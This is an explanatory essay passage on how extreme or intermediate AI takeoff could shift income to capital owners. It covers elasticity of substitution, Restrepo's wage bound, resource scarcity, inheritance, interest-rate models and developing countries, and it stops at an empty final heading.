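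Some of the commitments are hard to reverse. In February 2026, Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme for its expansion. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. A company has to pay its lenders and landlords even if its customers don't come. Bankruptcy seems unlikely for Microsoft or Alphabet, which have very profitable older businesses, but a company with more debt and less other income could fail much sooner.

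After a bankruptcy, new owners could buy the data centres cheaply and charge less for computing, so the original investors' losses would become savings for AI companies or their customers.

### What would change the length of the window

Learning from users could prolong the leading laboratories' advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on direct user feedback, since developers of downloadable models see less of how people use them. It also predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, where customers have little reason to pay for the most capable model. High returns could therefore end early for routine office tasks but last longer for difficult research or engineering. If customers found it hard to switch providers, returns would last longer for routine work too.

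Owners of equipment would earn high returns for longer if chip factories or power supplies took years to expand. A dominant company might also choose to build less to keep computing scarce and expensive. Lenders could prolong the scarcity by refusing to finance new data centres, though this might bankrupt some existing owners.

Faster AI progress could lengthen or shorten the period of high returns. Each large improvement creates new demand for computing, and a series of them could keep returns high for much longer than a single shortage would. But faster progress also makes old chips obsolete sooner and brings full automation closer.

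## Why could nearly all income go to capital in an extreme takeoff?

In an extreme takeoff, machines can multiply much faster than the human workforce. If each new machine is almost as useful as the last, machines eventually do almost all the work and their owners receive almost all the income. This is why Trammell and Patel expected in December 2025 that Piketty's theory would hold once machines no longer needed workers.

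Their definition of full automation requires only that capital is plentiful and that machines can make every product or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production would no longer depend on them.

### Why capital has needed workers so far

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), the review of 2,419 estimates that Trammell cites, puts the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9. It concludes that the average would be only 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and excluding comparisons between countries and studies that ignore how firms choose their amount of capital. Neither review supports Piketty's assumption that the elasticity is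 above 1.

Trammell and Patel find further evidence in what inventors have worked on. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work equally well. Making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. If firms had typically been in that position, inventors would have concentrated on getting more out of machines, but they have mostly looked for ways to get more out of each worker. This suggests workers were the scarce input.

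The history of growth also fits this view, since the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time. If machines could have multiplied without more workers, each improvement in technology would have made them multiply faster, and growth would have kept accelerating.

Piketty's evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, when both countries had unusually little capital relative to output and capital's share of income was also low. If capital and labor were complements, scarce capital should have received a larger share. But governments regulated capital heavily in those years, which may have kept its share low. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods.

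All of this evidence comes from industries that still need people. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital receives only about half of the income if we also count the suppliers, as Trammell pointed out in a 2026 conversation with Patel and the economist Alex Imas. We therefore can't infer from the old estimates how easily future machines will replace labour, though they show how much would have to change for nearly all income to go to capital.

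### A hundred times more capital

The standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution shows how much the elasticity matters:

Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity. Output Y, capital K and labour L are all relative to today's amounts, so they start at 1, and a is capital's share today. If firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, the capital share is

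a K^((σ−1)/σ) ÷ [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]

Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income, and the capital stock then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio of capital income to labor income grows by the square root of 100, or tenfold. The capital share becomes 0.4 × 10 ÷ (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or about 87 percent. The table gives the results for the 100-unit economy.

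| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Output | Income of capital owners | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 165.6 | 1.1 | 164.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 631 | 252 | 379 |
| 2 | 87% | 2,116 | 1,840 | 276 |
| Perfect substitutes | 98.5% | 4,060 | 4,000 | 60 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, accumulating so much capital would cost the owners nearly all their income from it. The estimates from Knoblach and colleagues imply a capital share of between 0.2 and 25 percent after the same increase, so in an economy like today's, accumulation alone would not give capital owners most of the income.

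At an elasticity of 2, wages rise 4.6-fold, but workers still become much poorer relative to owners because labour's share falls from 60 to 13 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows formally that more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only above a higher threshold.

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding more machines doesn't raise wages, because each machine does the same work independently and doesn't make workers more productive. Machines and people are perfect substitutes in Korinek's equation for the age of advanced AI, which adds them together.

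The table changes only the amount of capital, but the elasticity would probably also rise as machines learned to do more kinds of work. An economy might therefore start near the second row and move down the table. Nobody has measured where it would end up. Trammell and Patel's argument requires only an elasticity above 1, not perfect substitutes, as long as capital keeps growing.

### Growth without more workers

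Growth in rich countries now depends on new technology that makes each worker more productive. If machines can run and build other machines, reinvestment is enough to keep the economy growing. The capital stock then grows at the rate

s × A − d

where s is the part of output that people reinvest, A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and d is the part of the capital that wears out.

At today's returns, that growth would be slow. A unit of capital earns about 11.5 percent a year and loses 5 percent to wear. If owners reinvested half of what their machines produced, the capital stock would grow by less than 1 percent a year. But if a group of robots and factories could produce its own value in a year, reinvesting half would make capital grow by 45 percent a year. An extreme takeoff therefore requires machines that can do every job and also reproduce quickly. Better technology would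 then permanently raise the growth rate by increasing A.

Someone also has to pay for the machines. Part of today's saving comes from wages, so automation can shrink one of its own sources of funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which savings from capital and AI labour can finance further automation without workers' savings. In the paper's model, replacing workers can make breakaway more secure even when it slightly reduces output, because it shifts enough income to the owners of machines. Machines could therefore be technically able to copy themselves before their owners had enough income to pay for the copies.

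### Pay when computing can do any job

If people still work after full automation, competition from machines limits what they can earn. Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that wages tend towards the value of the computing needed to do the same work.

In Restrepo's model, people or computing can do any task. For physical tasks, "computing" includes the energy and machines involved. Some tasks are bottlenecks, such as producing energy or food, because the economy can't keep growing without more of them. Others, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, are supplementary. As computing becomes abundant, firms automate all the bottlenecks. In the simplest case, where every task is a bottleneck, output becomes

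Y = A (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing, H is the computing it would take to replicate all human work, and A is what a unit of computing adds to output.

Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing to do an accountant's work for a year, and each unit adds $50 to output. The accountant earns $50,000. If the economy then gets ten times as much computing, the accountant still earns $50,000, because hiring an accountant still saves 1,000 units worth $50 each. If all workers are like this one, and the amount of computing grows from 9 times what it would take to do all their work to 99 times, labour's share of income falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

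The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. A potter or a hotel host could keep a job that nobody automates, but only at a wage below the cost of the computing needed to do it. At a higher wage, automating the job would be cheaper.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how much computing this would take. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate puts the world's computers at about 10^21 in total. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times that capacity. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace it would match the brains between about 2050 and 2060. It could happen much earlier, because companies are now building faster and software may need far less computing than a brain does for the same job. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, see a risk that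 it could happen later, because the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent around 2000 to 8 percent between 2008 and 2013.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before computers could do any work. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy without computing doesn't show whether today's workers would gain.

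Restrepo's result and the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh find can both be true, because wages could fall a long way from their peak and still be higher than they were before AI. Just before full automation, people with a skill that machines still lack can earn very high wages because everything else depends on them. When machines learn the last part of their job, their pay drops to the cost of the computing needed to do it. Restrepo expects sudden drops mainly when computing is already plentiful and firms are waiting for better software. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change more smoothly.

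Critics also question whether machines will ever do everything that matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will have to verify what AI systems do, and that the cost of doing so will limit growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can't do one essential physical task at any price, human labour keeps its place in the economy however much computing there is. If either limit holds, the takeoff remains intermediate.

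### Can the return stay high enough?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income considerably, but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. Albrecht argues that the more capital firms have, the less another machine adds to output, and the less they will pay for it. Savers supply capital only if it earns enough to replace what wears out and leave them perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for delaying their spending. Once the return falls to that level, they stop adding capital. By then capital's share might be 60, 70 or 80 percent, which would still leave a substantial share for labour.

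This objection is strong in the 100-unit economy, which starts with 350 units of capital. With an elasticity of 2, 5 percent depreciation, and savers who require a 3 percent return, accumulation stops when the capital stock reaches four times its current size. Capital's share is then 57 percent, far below the 87 percent in the table.

The hundredfold increase would be a bad investment at that elasticity. Owners would receive 1,840 units a year and spend 1,750 of them replacing worn-out equipment, leaving a net income of 90. Workers would receive 276. Owners would therefore get only about 25 percent of net income, meaning the income that people could spend without running down the capital stock. With perfect substitutes, the return doesn't fall as capital grows, and owners would keep 2,250 units after replacement, or 97 percent of net income.

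Besides substituting easily for workers, machines therefore have to be productive enough to cover wear and reward savers, no matter how many machines already exist. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, this would require technology about 1.75 times as productive as in the example.

Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes the requirement harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, capital has to earn 33 percent a year forever. In the example, technology would have to be about seven times as productive.

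This part of the argument includes the loss that progress causes but omits the gain. An old chip loses value because a new one does more for the same money, so the next dollar of saving buys more computing than the last one did. The 30 percent loss and the rise in productivity come from the same improvement, so we can't raise the rate of loss and leave productivity growth unchanged.

In the production function above, perfect substitution would not make labour worthless, contrary to Albrecht's further claim that it would do so however much capital there was. Workers would still receive 60 percent of income on the day machines became perfect substitutes, and their share would shrink only as machines multiplied. Restrepo's accountant keeps a wage for the same reason.

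The critique is most useful for judging how likely an extreme takeoff is and how long it could last. If capital is growing by tens of percent a year without human labour, its return is well above what savers need. Whether the return would stay that high is an open question, and Albrecht is right that "robots building robots" doesn't settle it. The phrase could mean that machines need fewer workers, that they get around shortages of materials, that they are cheaper to build, or that owners can move them anywhere. Each would help capital grow, but none guarantees that it would grow without limit.

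### Would people still pay for human work?

People may value some goods and services because a person provides them. Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues in *What will be scarce?* that this would keep labour a substantial part of the economy even if machines could replicate human production. Imas calls these goods and services the "relational sector", which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts.

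The argument starts from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, and people spent their money on other things. Research that Imas cites attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for personal services such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas expects spending to shift toward such services if AI makes everyone richer.

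In one experiment, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but just 21 percent more for an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that AI makes a work feel reproducible even when it is unique.

Trammell takes the idea seriously enough to give it a mathematical form. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that people's satisfaction is

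10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Human work is a minor pleasure in this formula, adding at most 1 point where machines can add 10. But there is a fixed amount of it, and people eventually have all the machine-made goods they want. If L stays at 1, human work receives 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

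This can happen even if robots multiply very fast. If one robot builds a hundred more in a year, but the price of a robot falls by more than 99 percent, those hundred together are worth less than the first one was. In the conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that spending on computing has similarly fallen as a share of the economy while the number of transistors has grown enormously. But he also notes that a three-year-old Nvidia chip now costs more to rent than it did when it was new, because better AI models have made computing more useful.

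Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought new products such as cars and smartphones, and singers still earn only a tiny share of total income. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as other companies developed alternatives. AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

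Enjoying human work also takes time. Someone who could spend the evening on astonishing machine-made entertainment might not want to see an ordinary play even if the ticket were free. Rich people could also compete for other things that would stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical objects, and governments could compete for military power. Some people never seem to have enough capital, because they want to explore space, support causes or own more than their rivals. A few such people who kept saving could come to own most of the wealth, and their spending would then determine much of what the economy produced.

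Imas replies that singers are a poor guide because most relational work would be part of a larger job. For instance, machines might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, while patients still pay extra for a person who explains the result and supports them. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

That number doesn't measure how much people will pay for human involvement for its own sake. Most of these workers have jobs today because machines can't yet look after a child or bathe a patient. The art experiment comes closer to measuring this, but it concerns a luxury for which people care who made it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask people to choose between a human nurse and an equally capable machine at different prices. Imas acknowledges that such data hardly exist, and claims only that labour's share may shrink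 but won't disappear.

Restrepo and Imas disagree about whether computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo assumes that enough of it can, since few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. Thompson and colleagues answer that this doesn't work for sport, where people pay to see human struggle. Both examples are convincing, and they suggest that the preference for people would be strong in some markets and weak in others. Trammell's historical evidence favours a low labour share overall, but he also thinks human work will slow the decline, which could matter a great deal to people living through it.

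Even a substantial labour share might not help most workers because, as Trammell observes in the Forethought essay, a few star entertainers could receive nearly all of it.

### If land, energy or materials run short

Machines need space, metals and power. If supplies of these can't keep up with demand, growth slows and the owners of these resources receive more of the income. But workers don't necessarily regain their old share, because these shortages don't make them harder to replace.

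Suppose that of every 100 units of income, 5 go to the owners of natural resources, 38 to the owners of machines and 57 to workers. Machines are perfect substitutes for workers, but natural resources complement both, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the supply of natural resources stays fixed.

| Who receives the income | Before | After |
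|---|---|---|
| Owners of natural resources | 5 | 928 |
| Owners of machines | 38 | 428 |
| Workers | 57 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 1,362 |

Wages fall by almost 90 percent because people and machines now compete for the same scarce resources. Capital's share still rises to more than 99 percent, since land and minerals are forms of capital. Albrecht is therefore right that a shortage of land would stop accumulation, but in this case accumulation stops too late to protect labour's share.

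This is also the main exception to Restrepo's result about wages. Workers who wanted to set up a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo notes that wages and resource income together would still rise, as they do in the table, from 62 units to about 934. He offers the reassurance that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but he ignores how unequally people own them, since many people have no land while everyone has their own labour.

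The example may exaggerate the danger. With an elasticity of 1, resource owners would keep their 5 percent and wages would fall by about 17 percent. AI could also find new deposits, produce cheaper energy and develop substitutes for scarce materials, as people have done before. According to Trammell and Patel, owners of natural resources now receive only about 5 percent of world income, much less than in the distant past. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time. It would approach 100 percent only near the limits of technology, when solar panels and robot factories had filled the available land.

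If resources did become the bottleneck, the winners could be quite different from today's AI investors. Outside the United States, governments usually own the oil and minerals in the ground, although the companies that extract them keep part of the income. The Gulf states already attract American data centres because they have plentiful energy. Poor countries with large deposits could benefit too, but foreigners own much of these countries' natural resources, including about half of South Africa's. But as long as resources' share of income stays near 5 percent, even a country with excellent deposits would receive only a small part of the world's income.

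Cheap land could also become valuable. Montana pasture costs little today, largely because it has few uses besides grazing cattle. It would be worth far more to someone who needed space for solar panels and had already used up the better sites.

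## Would today's owners be the ones who gain?

In an extreme takeoff, today's richest people would probably stay ahead for decades, because nobody could catch up with them by working. But owning capital today wouldn't guarantee gains. New firms could take business from the ones people now own, heirs could spend their fortunes, and owners who had to sell at a bad time could lose money even as profits rose. In an intermediate takeoff, people could still make fortunes through work, so there could be much more turnover among the rich.

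### Two families with the same start

Suppose two families each have $100,000 and no wages, and capital earns 25 percent a year. The first family reinvests everything, so its wealth grows 25 percent a year. The second spends a fifth of its income, so its wealth grows 20 percent a year.

| Year | Family growing at 20% | Family growing at 25% | Faster family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
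| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 10 | $619,000 | $931,000 | 60% |
| 20 | $3.8 million | $8.7 million | 69% |
| 30 | $23.7 million | $80.8 million | 77% |

By year 30, the second family owns less than a quarter of the two families' combined wealth, though it can spend more than $1 million a year. The first family has spent nothing up to that point.

At ordinary growth rates, wages can make up for such a difference. If one family's wealth grew by 4 percent a year and the other's by 5 percent, the first would be about $108,000 behind after 30 years, and it could have caught up by saving $2,000 of its wages each year. At 20 and 25 percent, the first family would be $57 million behind and would have had to save about $48,000 a year.

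Trammell and Patel expect rich people's wealth to grow faster than other people's, mainly because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty found, for example, that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Large investors can hire better managers and buy into private firms that are closed to most people.

If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, inequality would eventually stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. If differences in saving or returns persisted, inequality would keep growing beyond 0.95.

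### Who would end up with the most

In the long run, Trammell and Patel expect most of the world's wealth to belong to people who

- start out richest,
- save the most,
- take the right amount of risk, and
- can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing.

The right amount of risk here is the amount that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double in a year or lose 60 percent. Its average return is 20 percent, but someone who put everything into it would have only 80 percent of their starting money after one good year and one bad year. Someone who put in a third each year and kept the rest in cash would have about 107 percent of their starting money. The Kelly rule, a formula for the size of bets, gives one third as the best fraction.

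If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule eventually own almost everything. Skill at choosing investments would matter little, because people with the same budget could buy equally good AI advice. A poor person who wanted to catch up with the richest would have to take much more risk and would probably lose everything.

"Eventually" could be a very long time, however. The typical family in the richest tenth of Americans has about $3.6 million. If that family's wealth grew by 20 percent a year, a family starting with $36,000 would need about 113 years to overtake it, even if the poorer family's wealth grew by 25 percent a year. By then, the richer family's wealth would have multiplied more than 800 million times, so the economy would probably reach some physical limit first. Starting wealth would therefore matter much more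 than patience for the first few decades of an extreme takeoff.

### Inheritance instead of wages

Most young people now start with little and build up wealth by saving part of their pay. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Knowledge and talent would matter far less, and family size would matter more. Splitting a fortune among three children instead of leaving it all to one would shrink each child's share by about as much as if the fortune had grown at 20 percent a year instead of 25 for 30 years.

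Large fortunes have often shrunk because somebody spent them. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy, the descendants of a big spender could almost never recover. They expect wealthy families to use trusts more, giving heirs an income but not letting them spend the capital quickly. AI systems might also follow a dead person's instructions better than human trustees do.

If people lived much longer, their children would wait longer to inherit. An heir might be relatively poor for most of a long life and enormously rich for the last two or three decades. Parents could prevent this by giving their children money earlier.

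Charitable foundations could become some of the largest owners. American law requires most of them to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year. At a 7 percent return, a foundation that spends the minimum grows by roughly 2 percent a year. At a 25 percent return, it would grow by about 20 percent, as fast as the second family in the example.

Governments can change inheritance rules. Most Western countries once let landowners tie an estate to their descendants through a fee tail, which prevented any heir from selling it, but abolished the practice one to two centuries ago. Whether inheritance preserves today's fortunes will depend partly on whether voters accept trusts that last for generations.

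### When founders are software

Today, new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than people with older fortunes. Much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand quickly and take customers from established ones. A founder with little money can get a large stake in such a firm because investors need the founder's ideas and work.

Anthropic's seven co-founders, for instance, still owned about 9 percent of the company when it went public. If AI could found and run a company just as well, an investor could pay for the computing and keep all the shares, with no reason to give anyone such a stake. That is why Trammell and Patel expect this kind of turnover to end once entrepreneurs are themselves a form of capital that owners can pass on to their heirs.

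People without much money could also buy an AI entrepreneur if the price were low enough. But the same software could give thousands of customers the same idea, and competition would then probably reduce the profit from it. The larger gains would go to people who could afford to build on a large scale.

This applies only after full automation. In an intermediate takeoff, AI could help a small team build a large company, and investors would still need that team. Founders and early employees of AI companies have already become some of the richest people in the world, ahead of many families who have been wealthy for generations. Turnover among the rich could therefore rise for some years before it stops.

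### How existing owners could fall behind

People who own shares in today's companies don't automatically own the companies that will replace them. In the conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel notes that a very small part of the economy a century ago accounts for most of the value created since. A family that missed those few investments would have fallen behind even if it had saved diligently. Index funds have made such investments harder to miss, but they can't hold companies that don't exist yet.

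*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this risk. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from a specification by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the portion that goes to ordinary investors, so they consume 25 percent less than before. The gains go to founders, early investors and the owners of future firms. The portion of stock market dividends paid by listed AI companies rises from 15 to 32 percent, so owning their shares makes up for part of the loss. Investors will therefore pay much more for these shares. If the chance of such a leap is 1 percent a year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

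The 25 percent loss is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that shareholders would lose that much. Trammell is more optimistic about access and told Patel he expects it to become easier for ordinary people to own a share of everything.

Rich people also give money away or leave it to heirs who manage it badly. Imas mentions the industrialists who built libraries, and Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity. Patel doubts that this will always be enough to break up large fortunes. If a few people lived much longer, or set up trusts that kept reinvesting, their fortunes could outgrow those of everyone who spent their money or gave it away.

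### Falling share prices and rising dividends

A boom in profits can make shares less valuable. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain, the price of a share depends on both its future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. In the simplest case,

P = D / r

where P is the price, D the yearly profit paid to the shareholder and r the interest rate. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 at an interest rate of 5 percent. If AI tripled the payment to $15 but raised the interest rate to 20 percent, the share would be worth only $75.

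Expectations of very fast growth would tend to raise interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) argues that fear of human extinction would also raise them, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money.

If investors expect profits to keep growing at a rate g, the price is D / (r − g). Prices then fall if the gap between the interest rate r and the growth rate g widens enough to outweigh any immediate increase in profits. Economists disagree about whether this would happen. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that faster growth would in practice lower share prices.

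A lower price doesn't hurt an owner who keeps the share and lives on the dividends. In the example, that owner's income triples. But a retired couple who had to sell shares to pay their bills would lose, and so might an investor who had borrowed against shares. Holders of long-term bonds could do much worse, because their payments wouldn't rise. If interest rates rose from 3 to 12 percent, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 92 percent of its value. People with cash to invest at the new rates would gain at the expense of people who had to sell.

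### A race to save before AI arrives

If wealth at the start of an extreme takeoff determines who owns the most later, people have a reason to build it up beforehand. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how this could affect interest rates.

In the model, AI replaces all human workers at an uncertain date, and productivity then grows by 30 percent a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does it, and each household receives the income from some of this AI labour. A household's allocation is proportional to

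(household's capital ÷ average capital)^λ

with both amounts measured on the day AI arrives. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21 percent more.

Maresca uses two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the next few years. The table shows interest rates in the first year after people begin to expect AI.

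| Forecast and length of loan | Equal allocation (λ = 0) | In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | Strongly favours the rich (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Cotra, 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus, 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| Metaculus, 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

These rates are high because only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that claim and wants compensation. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because everyone is buying so much of it.

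All households in the model start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so nobody gets ahead. They consume less and end up with the same allocation as if none had joined the race. Real households have unequal wealth, and a family that needs all its pay for rent and food couldn't join, so the race would probably favour those who were already rich.

The numbers are not realistic forecasts. Households in the model save about 80 percent of the economy's output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. The race also depends on assuming that a fixed amount of AI labour is divided up on a single day. If people could keep building more AI afterwards, being early would still help, but a latecomer could buy in.

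A second model by Maresca gives nearly the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero even though economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The extra return on shares over safe loans grows from 6 to more than 20 percentage points. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that people who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately to protect themselves, and their savings push down the safe rate. Maresca regards the two models as the ends of a range of possibilities.

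The second model has worse consequences for people with few assets. If safe savings earned nothing and shares earned 20 percent, the kind of capital people owned would matter far more than how carefully they saved. After 30 years, a saver with $10,000 in the bank would still have $10,000, while a shareholder who started with the same amount would have about $2.4 million.

Bond markets have shown no sign of the first kind of race. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi) found that long-term American interest rates typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Rates on inflation-protected government bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The fall fits Maresca's second model better, but investors may not have expected AI to transform the economy. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich,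 2026) reports that by August 2026, spending on data centres was pushing interest rates up, though weaker investment in housing offset the effect.

### What drives concentration in a simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households as machines take over most work. Some households consistently earn higher returns than others, as researchers have found in real data. The table shows what happens to wealth, without taxes or transfers, when these differences in returns are smaller or larger. The middle row is the main case.

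| Typical difference from the average return | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

Wossnig also varied eight of the model's settings together, in a version with a wealth tax, to see which most affected inequality. The size of the differences in returns had the largest effect, with an index of 0.61, where 1 would mean that a setting was involved in all of the variation in inequality. The index was 0.24 for how long a household's advantage lasted and 0.11 for the rate at which people died and newcomers with little wealth replaced them.

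The simulation supports the idea that lasting differences in returns can concentrate wealth even if nobody has special talent or luck at the start. Concentration is limited in the model because workers keep buying shares out of their wages, which follows from the assumption that capital and labour are complements, and because newcomers with little wealth replace 2 percent of households each period. After full automation, wages would do little to spread ownership, and large inheritances would mean fewer people started with little. Wealth could therefore become considerably more concentrated than in the table.

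### Could poor countries still catch up?

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers whose abilities were underused and who could become much more productive with imported machines and know-how. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's relative income will depend roughly on how much capital it had at the start.

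Suppose a rich country has 20 times as much capital per person as a poor one, and capital grows by 20 percent a year in both. The poor country would reach the rich country's starting level in a little over 16 years, which would be a very large improvement in living standards. But the rich country would still have 20 times as much capital per person. The poor country could also grow more slowly if it had to spend a larger share of its income on basic needs.

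Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. Many developing countries export goods made with cheap labour, such as clothing. If robots in rich countries can make the same goods for less, the price of those exports falls, and the exporting country can afford fewer imports. A national government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its borders, but there is no world government to do this when the winners live in California and the losers in Bangladesh.

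This could begin well before full automation, because machines would only need to do the work a country exports. Korinek and Stiglitz think that countries such as China, which have already moved beyond cheap labour, may be among the winners. Poor countries might also benefit from cheap AI doctors, teachers and engineers. Imas told Patel that some countries could skip stages of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany.

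Exporters of natural resources might do better, since machines need energy and metals. But AI may help factories and transport networks use less of them. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, resource exporters receive a fixed share of world output. If new technology cut that share from 20 to 10 percent, world output would have to double to keep their income the same. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to reduce the demand for resources overall, although they noted that data centres use a lot of electricity. They wrote before the current boom in data centre construction, which has so far increased demand for power. Exporters of oil, gas or copper could therefore gain for some years but lose later.

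A country can also lose ownership of its capital if it imports AI. In Wossnig's simulation, a foreign AI company charges a country's firms well above its costs, and these extra profits come to about 13 percent of the country's output every year. The company's owners use the money to buy local assets and end up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the same profits go to domestic owners, the capital stays in domestic hands, but wealth is more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54.

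The 70 percent figure depends on two strong assumptions. Wossnig sets the size of the extra profits in advance, and foreign owners in the main version can spend them only on local assets. If they bought goods from the country instead, they would acquire less of its capital. But if the company's profits grew as more of the economy came to depend on its AI, the company could end up owning nearly everything.

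Poor countries could protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that benefit from AI before those shares become more expensive. Trammell suggested to Patel that governments could do this through a state fund or by helping citizens invest. If capital earned 25 percent a year, $100 invested for each person would grow to about $80,000 in 30 years. Trammell also favors continuing to train workers, in case full automation takes a long time.

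A fund like this would have to own shares in the companies that profit from AI. If AI becomes as widely available as electricity, Imas expects its benefits to spread to firms of all kinds, so an ordinary index fund would be enough. But if a few companies keep most of the profits, a country that owns none of their shares could miss most of the gains, however much it has invested elsewhere.

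## Would ownership claims still be honoured?

The forecasts of extreme inequality assume that owners keep receiving their income. In an intermediate takeoff this is a fairly safe assumption, apart from higher taxes, because companies, armies and governments still need people. It is much less safe in an extreme takeoff, because whoever controls the machines might be able to refuse to pay shareholders and face few consequences.

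### What the inequality forecast takes for granted

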